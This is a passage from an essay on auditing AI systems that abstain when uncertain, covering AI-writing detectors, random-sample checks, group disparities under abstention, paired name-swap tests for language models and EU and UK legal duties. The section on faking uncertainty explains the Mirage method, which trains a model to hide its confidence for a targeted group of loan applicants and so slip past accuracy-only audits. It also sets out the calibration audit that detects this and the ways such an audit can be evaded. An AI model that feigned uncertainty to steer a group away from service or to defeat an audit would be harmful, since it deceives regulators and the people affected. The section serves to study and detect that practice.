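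The detector's vendor can't fill in the bottom row, so the university has to record what happened after each abstention: how long the review took, what evidence the reviewer added, and whether the student was cleared, was penalised or is still waiting.

An auditor should also check how well the system chooses which cases to refer to a human. The legal AI system that Saka tested referred nearly all the cases it would have got wrong, but the results imply that it would have got roughly 85% of the referred cases right. An auditor therefore needs to report unnecessary reviews as well as caught errors.

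### Cases nobody investigated

A real university usually learns who wrote an essay only by investigating, and it mostly investigates essays that the detector flagged. It may never find out about the AI-written essays that the detector cleared.

Lenders have a similar problem because they see who repays only among the people they accept. The 2026 paper *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* calls it naive to measure the gap between groups only among accepted people. A lender can use a model to predict the missing outcomes, but the model's errors can distort the measured gap. A university that used a second detector to label texts whose authorship is unknown would risk repeating the first detector's mistakes.

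Random checks provide better evidence. Suppose the university investigates 200 of the 800 "undetermined" essays and 400 of the 8,805 that the detector cleared, choosing both samples at random. It finds that AI wrote 22 essays in the first sample and 2 in the second. Each sampled "undetermined" essay represents four, which gives an estimate of 88 AI-written essays in that group. Each sampled cleared essay represents about 22, which gives an estimate of 44.

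The second estimate is very rough, because finding 2 in 400 is compatible with anywhere from about 5 to 160 AI-written essays among those the detector cleared. The university could narrow this range by checking more of the cleared essays with high scores, then weighting each result to account for its chance of selection.

Rafe and Das used weighted samples to compare their crash-report model with 2,416 blinded human judgments. The model agreed more closely with those judgments than with the official database, which often omits events that the police accounts mention. A university's past misconduct findings may be an equally poor substitute for the truth.

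A check also has to be able to establish whether the student used AI, for example by looking at drafts and asking the student about the essay. The investigator shouldn't see the detector's score first. Checks take up honest students' time, so the university should tell students that it chose them at random. It could also promise not to punish anyone based on the check, which would give students less reason to hide AI use.

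Police could audit a face search system by rerunning searches from cases in which other evidence later identified the culprit, including searches that originally returned nobody. This avoids investigating random people from a photo database, which wouldn't be reasonable. The results could still be too optimistic, because solved cases may be easier than unsolved ones.

### When abstention widens the gap between groups

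Abstaining on uncertain cases can leave some groups worse off even if the institution is honest. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained models on five data sets in which a misleading feature often accompanied the right answer. They then raised the confidence required for a verdict and tracked the accuracy of the verdicts in each group. Average accuracy rose on every data set, but the least accurate group often didn't benefit:

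| Data set | Task | Misleading feature | Accuracy for the least accurate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Identify hair colour | Gender | Fell |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| Waterbirds | Distinguish waterbirds from landbirds | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Detect fluid around the lung | A medical device in the X-ray | Mixed |
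| MultiNLI | Judge how two sentences relate | Negation words | Rose slowly |

On MultiNLI, when the model went from answering every case to answering half of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the least accurate group and from 77% to 95% for the next group.

Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on chest X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. Because the model assigns high confidence to these wrong answers, a confidence threshold doesn't remove them.

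Jones and colleagues explain the pattern using the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. With a threshold of $\tau$, the model abstains on margins between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(x)$ is the share of cases with a margin below $x$, the accuracy of the remaining verdicts is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}$$

"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" considers a system that declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. It proves that, for many symmetric distributions of margins, including the bell curve, raising the threshold increases accuracy on the cases the system answers if that accuracy starts above 50%, and decreases it if it starts below. A margin is the system's confidence, counted as negative when its answer is wrong. Suppose the margins follow bell curves with a standard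 deviation of 1, centred on 1 for 95% of people and on −0.5 for the other 5%. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increases overall accuracy from 81% to 93%, but reduces accuracy for the smaller group from 31% to 18%.

Researchers retrained the models to minimise the error of whichever group had the highest error, so that accuracy was more equal across groups before the models abstained. Abstention then consistently improved accuracy for the least accurate groups. This method requires training data labelled by group, which institutions don't always have.

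In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in models that predict quantities instead of categories. They propose that accuracy should improve for every subgroup as coverage falls, and give two training methods that aim for this. An auditor can check this criterion without changing the model by plotting a separate risk-coverage curve for each group.

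Another approach, from Schreuder and Chzhen's *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021), lets an institution choose how often the system abstains for each group. It also equalizes the rate of positive verdicts across groups among the cases the system decides. The method can adjust an existing classifier using cases without known answers, which helps when ground truth is scarce.

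However, two groups can be accused at equal rates and still face unequal errors. In the essay example, accusations made up 4% of verdicts on first-language writers and 5% on second-language writers, but the share of false accusations was five times as high for the second-language writers. Schreuder and Chzhen also assume that people handle the abstained cases accurately and fairly. They warn users not to overlook this assumption, which would not hold for the university's staff.

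Abstention rates shouldn't always be equal. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict students' answers, with overall abstention set at 20%. The rates for female, male and unspecified-gender students were all between 19% and 22%. By school year, they ranged from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes this difference to the difficulty of the cases, so it doesn't classify it as unfair. That could justify the gap, but an auditor would still want to see the error rates and the consequences of abstention for each age group.

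Small groups are a further difficulty because a model with few examples of a group has little basis for confidence. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes using evidence from the broader groups that contain a small group, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This would spare small groups some delays, but a prediction based on a larger group could be wrong for the people who differ most from that group.

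### Faking uncertainty

An institution could also make its system abstain on people it doesn't want to serve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls this "strategic abstention". *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that marks certain applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a review so tedious that many give up, which means regulators see few outright refusals.

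Rabanser and colleagues showed how to build such a system with a training method they call Mirage. The lender chooses a target group and trains the model normally on everyone else. For the target group, it trains the model to keep the right answer but with little confidence. With $C$ possible answers, the correct one gets a target probability of

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the lender chooses. With two possible answers and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the model should give the right answer with 60% confidence. A lender that abstains below 70% would then send nearly the whole group to review, while still knowing which applicants were likely to repay.

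In a test on credit data, the targets were people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. They made up about 2% of the data. The model's accuracy on them stayed at about 94%, so an audit that measured only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

A calibration test can find the problem because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. But lenders may not want to reveal their models, so Rabanser and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The audit works like this:

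1. The lender makes a cryptographic commitment to one model, so that it can't substitute another during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies cases with known answers.
3. The lender runs the model on them and proves that the resulting probabilities came from the committed model.
4. The protocol groups the predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy.
5. The auditor learns whether every gap is below an agreed limit, and nothing else about the model.

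In the credit test, Mirage raised the average calibration error only from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, but the error in the targeted confidence range was 11 points. For the targeted applicants alone, it should have been about 34 points. The range probably also included applicants about whom the model was truly uncertain, which lowered the measured error. A smaller target group could be even harder to detect, so auditors should also test calibration separately for groups the institution might want to avoid.

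The proof took about 0.4 seconds per case for the credit model and 333 seconds for a model that estimated age from photographs of faces. An audit of 1,000 cases would take about 7 minutes for the credit model but almost four days for the face model.

The test works only if the auditor's cases include enough people from the target group. It also assumes that the model was well calibrated before any tampering. A failed test doesn't prove intent, because ordinary mistakes also cause poor calibration. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further. A dishonest lender could still pass by using an untampered model and setting a higher confidence threshold for one group, or by leaving that group's applications in a queue. To detect this, an auditor needs the records of what happened after each abstention.

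### Paired tests for language models

A language model that judges a written case file may react to details that have nothing to do with guilt. An auditor can test for this by making two copies of a file, changing one detail and comparing the answers. For a model that helps with suspected AI writing, the tests might include:

| Change to the file | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Add a revision history with six hours of steady typing | Less support for an accusation |
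| Add a revision history in which the whole essay appears at once | More support for an accusation |
| Add a second detector that is no better than a coin toss | None |
| Change the student's name | None |
| Change the order of the possible answers | None |

The first two tests check whether the model responds to the strength of the evidence. A model that answers "undetermined" to every version would pass the last three, so the auditor needs both kinds. The audit includes the coin-toss detector because mock jurors have changed their verdicts after hearing a witness whose testimony carried no information. The order of the answers matters because it can bias a model's choice, according to research cited by Rafe and Das.

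Suppose an auditor prepares two versions of each of 500 files, one about "Emily Clark" and the other about "Mei Chen". The model gives the same answer to both versions of 470 files. In the other 30, it gives Mei the harsher answer 24 times and Emily 6 times. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 700 audits. Without the pairs, the auditor could easily dismiss the difference in overall accusation rates, which might be a few percentage points.

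The auditor should count abstentions separately from accusations. A model might accuse Mei no more often than Emily but still answer "undetermined" for Mei in cases where it clears Emily. It also helps to run each version several times, since a model can answer the same file differently each time. Repeating the test with the exact instructions staff use also helps, since small changes to a prompt greatly affected how often models picked a side when the evidence conflicted.

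Changing a student's name can't reveal every kind of bias. If a model treats a second-language writer's style as a sign of AI use, it will do so under either name. Testing for that requires real essays with known authors, some writing in their first language and some in a second. Some changes of identity should also change the answer. If a detector is known to make more mistakes on second-language writing, a model told the student's first language has good reason to give the score less weight. The auditor should therefore write down the expected effect of each change before running the test.

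### Legal duties in Europe

An audit can also affect what the law requires. In the SCHUFA ruling (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023), the CJEU treated a credit score as a decision because banks relied on it so heavily. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this conclusion depends on a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. An institution's count of how often its staff overrule a score could therefore become legal evidence.

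If the EU data protection rule on automated decisions does apply, it prohibits the decision unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The person doesn't have to invoke the prohibition. Where an exception applies, she must still be able to give her side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

The ruling doesn't discuss abstention, but its reasoning could extend to it. If a bank refuses almost everyone a system marks "undetermined", that label determines the outcome as much as a low score does, and the legal result should be the same.

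The EU's AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. The list covers some uses of face recognition. It also covers systems that detect cheating during tests, but it may not cover a detector for take-home essays. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much and override their output.

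These oversight duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The rules on explanations are less clear. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that rely on the output of most Annex III systems and significantly affect someone. That person can ask the institution to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the system first abstained, a useful explanation would have to include what the reviewer added.

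Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which delays the first three sections of Chapter III but doesn't mention Article 86, the right to an explanation. The law firm Steptoe says that the amendments leave the dates of other obligations unchanged. The right therefore seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so an institution could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

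The 2026 amendments may make audits easier. Without sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, an institution may be unable to compare errors and abstentions between groups. The amendments extend the legal basis for processing such data to organisations that use AI systems, but only where the processing is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, and subject to safeguards.

British equality law could also limit how an institution uses abstention. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines systems that hide uncertain predictions from a human decision-maker. A confidence threshold that applies to everyone can still disadvantage a protected group if the model is uncertain about its members more often. The institution would then have to show that the threshold is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, taking less discriminatory alternatives into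 account.

An institution can show an uncertain prediction with a warning instead of hiding it. Sargeant and colleagues think this is easier to defend legally, because everyone goes through the same process and the reviewer keeps the information. They are less sure that it leads to better decisions. They cite research on lenders in which most human overrides were either no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged. In the wildlife experiment, seeing predictions that were little better than chance made people less accurate. An institution choosing between the two options would therefore need to test both with its own reviewers and compare the errors for each group.
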